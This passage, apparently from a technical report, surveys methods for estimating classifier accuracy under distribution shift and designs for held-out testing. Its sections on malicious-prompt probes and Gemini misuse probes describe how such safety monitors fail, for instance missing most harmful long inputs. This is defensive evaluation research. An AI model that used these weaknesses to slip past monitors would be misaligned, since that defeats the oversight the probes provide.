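If a filter has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% and flags 14% of messages, the formula gives a harmful share of 10% and a precision of 68%. If 2% of the harmless messages then belong to the hidden group, the filter flags 15.7% of messages. The estimated harmful share rises to 11.9%, although the true share is still 10%. The estimated precision rises to 72%, while the true precision falls to 60%.

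### Estimates from confidence

If a classifier's confidence is calibrated on the new data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. Networks are usually overconfident, so Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, correct for this with the difference of confidences (DoC):

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence).

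A network with 80% accuracy and 88% average confidence on old data is overconfident by eight percentage points. If its average confidence on new data is 75%, its estimated accuracy there is 67%, assuming its overconfidence stays the same.

Guillory and colleagues also tried to predict the loss of accuracy from distances between datasets, fitting the relationship on artificially distorted images. On natural shifts, such as drawings and video frames, these predictions were worse than those based on average confidence. Replacing the distances with the difference of confidences (DoC) cut the prediction error by nearly half.

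Average thresholded confidence (ATC) instead uses a confidence threshold t, chosen so that the share of old examples with confidence above t equals the accuracy on the old data. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new examples with confidence above t. For the message filter, t is about 69%.

Both methods can be tried on the two changes to the message filter.

| Data | True accuracy | DoC estimate | ATC estimate |
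|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| With 100 hidden messages | 94.05% | 95.05% | 95.05% |
| All scores raised by the app update | 87% | 93% | 92% |

The update pushes many harmless messages close to the decision boundary, so both estimates fall, but not far enough. The filter is almost certain about the 100 messages in the hidden group, so they raise both estimates even though accuracy falls. Both estimates would be exactly right if those messages were threats.

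### Agreement on the line

Agreement between different models' predictions can also help estimate OOD accuracy, and measuring it requires no labels. Models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. When both accuracies are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the models often fall close to a straight line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when this happens, plotting OOD agreement against ID agreement for pairs of neural networks, with the same transform, gives nearly the same line.

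To use this, the evaluator takes several networks and calculates, for every pair, the share of inputs on which they agree, first on ID data and then on OOD data. Fitting a line to these points gives a slope a and an intercept b:

Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b.

Putting a network's ID accuracy into the same formula gives its estimated OOD accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to collect more in the same way. The agreement line between them has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, so a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has an estimated 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. A line fitted to labelled results gives 87.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, a second attempt, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the line fitted to labelled results gives 83.6%.

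A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. The table shows its average error in percentage points.

| New data | Agreement line | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs for ImageNet) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 |
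| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 |

In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement is close to a line. The evaluator can check agreement without labels, so they can see when the estimate may be unreliable. This is the method's main advantage over the others. The match between the two lines seems to hold only for neural networks. The refined method needs at least three networks, though these can be saved copies from a single training run.

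The warning would not help with a small hidden group. If several filters were trained on the same messages, they may all wrongly flag the chess talk, and the method treats this agreement as a sign of accuracy. A good linear fit over a whole dataset can also hide a subset in which models that are more accurate on the original distribution do worse, as OODSelect showed.

ID statistics alone are not enough to predict the drop in accuracy on shifted data. Guillory and colleagues point out that methods using only the model and its training distribution predict the same accuracy for every new dataset. On their natural shifts, assuming that accuracy stays unchanged was wrong by 23 points on average. Even when OOD accuracy follows a linear trend with ID accuracy across models, the slope and intercept depend on the new data. A network with 95% ID accuracy would be expected to score about 88% on CIFAR-10.1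 and 84% on CIFAR-10.2, although the collectors of both datasets tried to imitate CIFAR-10.

### How the estimators compare

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimators in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between an estimator's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the estimator effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows results for three of the estimators on some of the datasets.

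| OOD data | ATC | DoC | Agreement | Effective, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9 |
| New artistic style (PACS) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Wildlife at new locations (Terra Incognita) | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1 |
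| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

Artificial distortions, on which most earlier papers tested their methods, are among the easiest cases. In the last three rows, which are the hardest, the new data consist only of a subgroup on which classifiers are known to do badly, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women. Yu and colleagues suggest that classifiers confidently give these men the wrong hair colour, so an estimator that relies on confidence ranks the models wrongly. When they instead tested each category of PACS separately, the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so small subsets are not a problem in themselves. Estimation fails when a subgroup breaks a pattern that the classifier relies on, and the hidden messages get past the filter in the same way.

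An estimator can have a high rank correlation with true accuracy across models and still give inaccurate estimates. The correlation shows that the estimator is useful for choosing among models, but an operator with one filter needs to know whether the filter's accuracy is 94% or 80%.

In October 2026, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, addressed a different weakness. A classifier that saw few examples of a class in training tends to be underconfident about that class and overconfident about common ones, and a single correction fits neither. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class j. In the class-specific version of DoC, this is

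d_j = average confidence on old inputs predicted as j − accuracy on those inputs,

and MOVAL subtracts d_j from the confidence of each new input predicted as j. Class-specific ATC uses a separate threshold for each class. The corrected probabilities also yield estimates of other metrics, such as TPR and precision.

On three image-classification tasks, class-specific thresholds reduced ATC's average error in estimating accuracy from 4.4 to 3.5 points, while DoC improved only from 10.4 to 9.8. An ensemble of three estimators had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Part of that advantage may come from choosing a different combination for each task and metric.

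The other metrics were much harder to estimate. The ensemble's average error was 0.08 for the AUC, 16 points for the TPR and 24 points for precision, which makes the precision estimate of little use to someone setting a threshold. Li and colleagues advise confirming precision with a modest labelled sample if positives are very rare or the class proportions have changed. They designed MOVAL for changes such as a new scanner and warn that it may fail if the relationship between confidence and correctness changes. Separate corrections for "harmful" and "harmless" wouldn't expose the chess messages, because the filter gives them the same label as real threats.

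### Deciding whether the drop is acceptable

Many operators only need to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive". The method uses labelled ID data to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from 12 features of its output, such as its confidence. It then averages the predicted probabilities over the test data and over the user's unlabelled data. The null hypothesis is that the user's average is lower by more than a margin m. The test returns "suitable" only if it rejects this hypothesis, so a sample that is too small gives "inconclusive".

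In nearly 29,000 runs on satellite images, with m set to zero, the test never returned "suitable" when accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the user's data. But the runs reuse the same three trained models and 46 blocks of data, so they are far from independent.

The error guarantee requires the predicted probabilities to be calibrated on the user's data, which nobody can check without labels. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 85% on test data where the true figure is 80%, and 72% on user data where the true figure is 60%. The estimated drop is 13 points and the real one is 20. With a margin of 15 points, the test would pass a model it should not. A small labelled sample from the user allows a correction:

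m′ = m + (test estimate − test accuracy) − (user estimate − user accuracy) = 15 + 5 − 12 = 8,

and with a margin of 8 points the model no longer passes. Pouget and colleagues didn't apply this correction in their experiments. They also say that the method covers average performance under covariate shift, and not cases where the worst result matters most.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) describes CALD, a detector of harmful shifts for prior-fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN classifies rows of a table after reading a labelled table as input, without retraining. CALD briefly retrains only the last part of the network to stay correct on some labelled familiar rows while changing its predictions on a new batch. If the new batch is also familiar, these goals conflict and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the batch is very different, the network can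 meet both goals and the loss ends up lower. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of runs with batches known to be familiar.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 shifts and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. With one of the two networks, TabICL, CALD flagged at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% on the other. On the seven benign shifts, it correctly left 57% of batches unflagged on average, but it flagged every batch on two of them. MSP, the simplest confidence score, flagged harmful shifts equally often and left 45% of benign batches unflagged, so CALD's improvement is modest. For the main results, the researchers chose CALD's learning rate using known OOD data, which an operator wouldn't have.

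They explain that CALD still raises false alarms because it responds to changes anywhere among the inputs, while accuracy falls only if more of the data lie where the model makes mistakes. They conclude that no monitor that looks only at features can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts.

### What a few labels can do

Labels from the new data remove the ambiguity between the two worlds, and finding a hidden group can take surprisingly few of them. If a group makes up a share e of the data, the chance that n random examples include none of it is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

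n ≈ 3 / e,

so about 300 random labels give a 95% chance of meeting a group of 1%, and about 3,000 a group of 0.1%.

An evaluator may draw messages from the hidden group without recognising them as a group. A sample of 300 messages would contain about three hidden ones, along with about 15 ordinary mistakes. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least three hidden messages, the evaluator needs about 630 labels. Sorting the mistakes by log loss helps, because each hidden message has a loss of 18.4 and the largest loss among ordinary messages in such a sample is usually 3 or 4.

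The evaluator can also choose which examples to label. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old data from new, then labelled the examples it most confidently classed as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. For the message filter, labelling the ten messages from the month that the second classifier scored as most likely to be new would be enough to expose the hidden group. Such a sample can't be used directly to estimate overall accuracy, since it overrepresents unusual inputs.

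Prediction sets that are reliable for every class require more labelled examples. Han and colleagues calculate that 90% coverage in every class, with 95% confidence, requires at least 42 labelled examples per class with two classes and 74 with 60 classes. With fewer, no useful threshold is possible, and the only safe set is one that always includes the class. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. If only 1% of messages are harmful, finding 42 harmful ones by random sampling means labelling about 4,200 messages.

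Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. Let ĉ(x) be the classifier's confidence that its answer to x is right, and let c(x) be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The estimated accuracy is

average of ĉ over the unlabelled data + average of (c − ĉ) over the labelled sample.

The first term is precise but may be badly biased, and the second measures and removes that bias. DoC makes the same kind of correction, but it measures overconfidence on the old data, while this method uses labels from the new data. If the labelled sample is random, the estimate is right on average, no matter how poor the confidences are. With the hidden group present, the message filter's average confidence is 95.05%, and the correction from the labelled messages lowers this by one point on average, to 94.05%.

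The better the classifier's confidence predicts its mistakes, the more the unlabelled data improve the precision of the estimate. With 300 labels and a very large number of unlabelled messages, the standard error falls from 1.37 points to 1.25, as much as it would from labelling about 60 more messages.

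## Test designs that hold out whole data sources

Developers can answer most questions about a shift with labels from new data, but they have no new data to label before a classifier goes into use. They can imitate new data by keeping part of their existing data out of training and testing on it. The part they keep out determines what the test measures.

Most developers choose the test set at random. A random split takes, say, 80% of the examples for training and the other 20% for testing, so each source supplies about the same share of both parts. The test estimates accuracy on more data from the same mixture, and a larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. It doesn't measure accuracy on a source outside that mixture. K-fold cross-validation has the same limit because it also divides the data at random, into K parts, and tests on each in turn.

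A random split can also put near copies of one example in both the training and test sets. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Each input was a window of L consecutive readings that started s readings after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared (L − s)/L of their readings, or 99.86% when L = 700 and s = 1. Among otherwise matched models, increasing s from 2 to 100 lowered the score on a random split by a median of 0.256, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the fall comes from having fewer training windows, and the rest from losing the near copies.

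### Designs that imitate a new source

The alternatives keep out something that could really be new to the classifier.

| Design | Training data | Test data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Part of every source | The rest of every source | Performance on more of the same |
| Leave one source out | All sources but one | The missing source, each in turn | Performance on a new source |
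| Split by time or site | Earlier data, or some sites | Later data, or other sites | Performance next year, or at the next site |
| Rising severity | Clean data | Increasingly distorted data | How much of a known change the classifier tolerates |

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is one of two benchmarks that made these designs common practice. It contains ten datasets that record where each example came from, such as a hospital, camera, region or user, with training and test sets fixed in advance. In some datasets, every test source is new, as with tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In others, the same sources appear in both sets in different proportions, and classifiers are judged on the source where they do worst. For example, a classifier of land use in satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

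Koh and colleagues included in *WILDS* only shifts that clearly lowered performance, and left out others they had tried, such as Yelp reviews by new users. *WILDS* is therefore good evidence of how much a realistic shift can lower performance, but not of how often shifts do so.

The other benchmark is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built from seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Each dataset has several sources, or "domains". A dataset with n domains requires n models, each trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Repeats increase the total, and *PGrad* (2023) ran 6n experiments per method.

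Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were mainly concerned with how developers choose a model's settings. *SAND-mask* (2021) lists DomainBed's three options. Developers can compare settings on a random 20% of each training domain, on each training domain in turn after leaving it out of training, or on the test domain itself. The last option is called the oracle because a developer facing a new source wouldn't have its labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They found that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as methods designed specifically for new domains.

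Leaving out a source predicts performance on a new one better than a random split does, at least for heart recordings. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources and four kinds of classifier. Random K-fold cross-validation consistently overestimated performance on a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates whose average error was close to zero, but the individual estimates varied more. Some variation is expected, because five sources give only five results.

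Such an estimate can be slightly pessimistic, since each test model learns from four sources and the final model from all five. It can also be too optimistic. Leinonen and colleagues excluded a sixth source, with 74 half-hour recordings, as too different from the others, but a hospital that later adopts the classifier may be just as unusual.

Testing a classifier on increasingly severe distortions shows how strong a change must be before performance falls, and it requires neither a second data source nor new labels. The tests of calibration on blurred and clouded images used this design. Koh and colleagues value such tests because each isolates one cause, but they warn that robustness to artificial distortions may not carry over to real shifts. They cite a method that made classifiers more robust on a standard set of photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images.

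The test data that differ most from the training data don't always reveal the most about a classifier. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer et al., 2023) introduced 69 distribution shifts for reward models, which judge which of two answers follows an instruction better. A model trained on Python programming scored 84% on American history, against 50% for guessing. Yet on examples designed to expose specific failures, such models often preferred the answer that resembled ordinary internet text over the one that followed the instruction. The history questions had not exposed this preference, probably because their correct answers also read more naturally. A good hold-out breaks a pattern the classifier may rely on, which a large change of subject doesn't guarantee.

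### The malicious-prompt study

*When Benchmarks Lie*, the study of malicious-prompt classifiers, shows how much the choice of split can matter. It combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. The tests treat two very similar datasets as one, which leaves 17. The classifiers are linear probes, which estimate the probability that a prompt is malicious from a weighted sum of a language model's activations.

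A probe trained to separate malicious from harmless inputs on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with five-fold cross-validation. Its AUC fell to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, where the probe never trains on the dataset it is tested on. The share of malicious-harmless pairs that it ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC fell by about as much or more for probes on three other language models.

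| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row are actually 16.9 points apart, so one of its figures must be slightly off.

Six of the datasets have official test sets from the same source as the training data. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on these test sets with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

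| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of that dataset. The official deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be noise, but the four largest gaps could not be explained that way.

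The enron dataset consists entirely of harmless office emails, so an accuracy of 82.6% means the probe flagged 17.4% of them as malicious. It flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in dolly_15k, a set of harmless instructions. The average false positive rate over all the harmless datasets was 6.8%, which would probably understate the rate for a company that used the probe to screen its email.

Strict thresholds made the loss more visible. At the usual threshold, the probe caught 67% to 99% of malicious prompts, depending on the category. With the threshold raised to give a false positive rate of 0.4% on the held-out harmless datasets, it caught 12% to 46%.

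### Recognising the dataset

The study suggests this happens because the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that has learned to recognise Enron emails can label one "harmless" without using any information about what the email asks for. This shortcut works on a random split, where the test emails come from the same collection as the training emails, but not on a dataset the probe has never seen.

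The datasets are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified the right dataset for 89.1% of prompts using the activations, and for 96.6% using features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from those activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, which are easier to interpret.) The shortcut is therefore available to the probes, but these results don't show that they use it.

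More direct evidence comes from the probe's weights. For each feature j, the study compares the weight w_j in the full probe with the weight after retraining without dataset i, and records the lowest ratio:

retention r_j = min over i of w_j(without i) / w_j.

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. In the study, a feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The cut-off is a matter of judgement, and the share of shortcuts on Llama rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

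Deleting all 14 of those features should have narrowed the gap if they caused it, but it changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Some of the same directions therefore seem to carry information about both a prompt's origin and its harmfulness, which would make the shortcut hard to remove. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

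The study therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. A left-out dataset may also contain kinds of malicious prompt that the other datasets lack, so the probe couldn't have learned them. When the study left out all the datasets in a category at once, accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, which supports this explanation too. Dataset recognition and missing content probably both contribute to the gap, in unknown proportions.

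### Could the test exaggerate the gap?

One objection concerns the way the study calculates AUC. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so the study pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a pooled AUC can fall just because their scores are not comparable. The best threshold did vary between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73. (Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, likewise advise reading a pooled AUC alongside the ranking within each programming problem.)

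Single-class test sets don't explain the gap in accuracy, because it also appears on the six datasets with both classes. It averaged 12.5 points over five of them and was 41.1 points on the sixth, which is 95% malicious. Under LODO, the separate AUCs for these six datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor on some of them. Several of the datasets with only harmless examples make the average gap smaller, because the probes do almost perfectly on them under either test.

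Part of the loss in accuracy still comes from a poorly chosen threshold, which could be corrected using labels from the new source. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 for all the datasets together raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848.

A completely new dataset may also be a harsher test than real use, where much of the traffic may be familiar. A LODO result estimates the OOD accuracy in the formula for a mixed test set, so forecasting overall accuracy also requires the OOD share, π. If a probe is 99% accurate on familiar prompts and 82% accurate on new ones, and 10% of the traffic is new, its overall accuracy is 97.3%.

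LODO can also be too lenient. If researchers built several datasets in similar ways, leaving one out changes little. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact duplicates in other datasets, so a left-out dataset is not entirely new. LODO also doesn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

The average LODO result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The study gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's AUC, which treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample. For an operator about to add a new source, the relevant sample is the 17 datasets. The probe's accuracy on them averaged 80.6% but ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. If they were a random sample of possible sources, the average would have a standard error of about four points, and accuracy on the next source could be almost anywhere between the lowest and highest of the 17 results.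 Results also don't carry over between language models. On one dataset, the Llama probe flagged 98.9% of malicious prompts and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe flagged none.

### From short inputs to long ones

Developers can also hold out inputs by a property such as length. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini only on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens (words or parts of words).

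| Probe | Harmful short inputs missed | Harmful long inputs missed | False alarms on long inputs | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, maximum over single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention, maximum over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

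The probes perform similarly on short inputs, and a random split of short data would have shown little more than the second column does. On long inputs, the linear probe misses almost everything. It averages its scores over all the tokens, so any one passage counts for less as the input gets longer. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but this helped only a little.

The weighted test error combines results from nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so the attention probe's error is only 3.5% even though it misses 88% of harmful long inputs. Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest average score over short windows of tokens worked nearly as well without that training. Taking the highest single-token score caught every harmful long input but also flagged 44% of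 the harmless ones, so a report on this shift has to give both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

### Reporting both the drop and the level

A test on held-out data measures both a model's performance on the new data and the drop from its performance on familiar data, and these two measures can favour different models. In *From Adults to Children* (October 2026), Inácio, Proença and Neves trained eight models on chest X-rays of adults and tested them on adults and children. They trained each model in three ways, ranging from adding a classifier on top of an unchanged network to retraining the whole network. They measured performance by AUC, averaged over five labels, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis.

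| Model | Part trained | AUC, adults | AUC, children | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Top only | 0.854 | 0.750 | 10.5 |
| MedCLIP | Top only | 0.920 | 0.793 | 12.7 |
| CLIP | Whole network | 0.817 | 0.685 | 13.2 |
| RAD-DINO | Whole network | 0.932 | 0.788 | 14.4 |
| BioViL-T | Top only | 0.807 | 0.392 | 41.4 |

CLIP has a smaller drop than RAD-DINO, but its AUC on children is ten points lower. Its drop is smaller partly because its AUC on adults was lower to begin with, and a model that guessed at random on both groups would have no drop. The AUC on children alone doesn't show whether a model was already weak on adults or failed to transfer. BioViL-T, for example, was nearly as good as CLIP on adults but worse than guessing on children.

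The drops can't be attributed to age alone, because the images of adults and children come from different datasets with different labelling. In the adult training data, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, while a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. Some diseases were also rare among the children, so the AUCs for those diseases are imprecise.

### Breaking a loss into its parts

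Platte and colleagues' study, published in September 2026, shows how much of an apparent loss can come from how the score is calculated. At their main site, an old silver mine, the classifiers chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a 25-metre stretch of gallery with a walking direction. The score was macro precision, which is precision averaged over the classes. Guessing would score about 0.01.

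Platte and colleagues compared three increasingly difficult tests across 112 matched configurations. The median score was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when neither the phone nor the person carrying it had appeared in the training data. They treat the random-split score only as an upper bound.

They returned 34 months later with a newer phone and tested the models without retraining them. For the most successful type of input, the median score had been 0.656 on a new person and phone. Calculated over all 95 classes, it was now 0.187, an apparent loss of 47 points. But the team could reach only 42 of the 95 classes on the second visit. The other 53 automatically scored zero, since any prediction that named them was wrong. Over the 42 classes present, the score was 0.422, and

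0.422 × 42/95 = 0.187.

The absent classes therefore account for 23.5 of the 47 points. Some of the rest comes from uncertain boundaries, because the mine's markers were gone and the team had to reconstruct their positions. Counting a neighbouring stretch as correct raised the score to 0.636, only two points below the original. However, random guessing would also produce about half of that gain, and the original score did not count neighbouring stretches as correct. Platte and colleagues conclude only that real change in the magnetic patterns lowered the score by at most 23 points.

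Leaving absent classes out of the score can hide mistakes, because predicting an absent place doesn't lower the precision of any place still present. Platte and colleagues therefore also report the share of predictions that fall in absent classes. Two types of input had similar scores on the 42 classes, 0.355 and 0.340, but 41% of predictions from the first were for absent places, compared with 12% from the second. Their plain accuracies were 23% and 31%, respectively.

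A single training run can also be misleading. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times, and 34 of the runs collapsed into giving the same answer for every input, so an operator who deployed a single run would have had a 44% chance of getting a useless model. The mean score was 0.325, about 30 times what guessing would achieve, but the 5% quantile (the score that 95% of runs exceed) was 0.0003. They therefore judge a configuration by its 5% quantile. The lowest score among at least 59 runs is a lower bound on that quantile with 95% confidence, for the same reason that a 5% limit on false alarms requires 59 harmless examples.

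For the stable configurations, the choice of test data mattered more than the training run. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.015, while chance differences in which 42 classes were reachable created an uncertainty of about ±0.08. The later data also came from only two walks by one person, so the result provides little evidence about how much performance varies between people.

### What a shift-aware report should contain

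1. The sources of the data, with the number of examples of each class from each source, and any duplicates or overlapping windows.
2. What the developers held out (a source, a site, a period or a property of the inputs) and why it resembles a change they expect. A random-split result belongs beside it as an upper bound.
3. The data that the developers used to choose settings and thresholds. If any came from the held-out source, the report should label the result as an oracle result.
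4. The result for every held-out source, including the worst. The uncertainty of an average over sources should reflect the number of sources as well as the number of examples.
5. The performance on familiar data, the performance on held-out data, and the difference.
6. The TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed before the test, and a tail metric for each end of the scores, with the number of examples behind each.
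7. The log loss, with the minimum probability used to calculate it. Someone should read the examples with the largest losses and report what they have in common, and whether their labels are right.
8. Any classes that are absent from the test data, the score over the classes that are present, and the share of predictions that name absent ones.
9. The spread of results over repeated training runs, including a low quantile.
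10. The class proportions and the share of unfamiliar inputs expected in use, from which readers can work out precision and overall accuracy.
11. After deployment, the results on a random, labelled sample of real inputs, large enough to be likely to include the smallest group that matters.

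## Why models that degrade under shift are still chosen

Results on both familiar and held-out data don't settle which model to use. Suppose message filter A is 96% accurate on familiar messages and 60% accurate on unfamiliar ones, while filter B is 94% and 85% accurate. If a share π of the messages is unfamiliar, then

accuracy of A = 0.96 − 0.36π

accuracy of B = 0.94 − 0.09π.

The two filters are equally accurate when 0.27π = 0.02, or π = 7.4%.

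| OOD share | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| 2% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| 7.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 91.3% |

On a test set with 2% OOD data, A's overall accuracy is 1.5 points higher. Someone who sees just this figure will pick A, and a larger test set would only make them more confident.

The OOD share π in future use is usually uncertain. Both formulas are linear in π, so expected accuracy depends only on the average share. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the share stays at 2% and a 20% chance that a large new customer raises it to 30%. The average is 7.6%, so B has a slightly higher expected accuracy, even though A will probably be the better filter.

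### The argument for choosing by ID accuracy

A developer who picks A without measuring OOD accuracy at all can defend the choice as follows:

1. Across many models, higher ID accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy.
2. The candidates resemble the models on which researchers observed this.
3. ID tests are cheap, while OOD tests need new data and new labels.

The main evidence that OOD accuracy tracks ID accuracy comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), for which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, after transforming both by Φ⁻¹, and often found an almost straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy. For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, old methods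 such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple theory of why a line might appear. Two equally common classes follow bell curves in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ). The shift moves the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

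Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and every classifier lies near the same line. If the distance between the classes shrinks to 60% of its original value and their spread grows by half, the line's slope is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. A classifier with 96% ID accuracy then has about 76% OOD accuracy, and one with 94% has about 73%.

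The theory requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. Chess talk might violate this condition, because a filter that relies heavily on words such as "black" and "attack" would lose more accuracy than one that relies on other evidence. θ·Δ would then no longer be small, and would vary between filters.

### Where the trend breaks down

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Among models with 95% ID accuracy on tissue slides from several hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. With simple random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% for noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

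Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a different and usually larger dataset, can change the trend between ID and OOD accuracy. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained only on wildlife. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 photographs without training on them also departed from the usual trend, losing less accuracy on new versions of the dataset. A developer can therefore use ID accuracy to rank models with similar pretraining, but may be misled when comparing models with different pretraining, as developers now often do. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing by ID accuracy only if the expected shifts are known to follow the trend.

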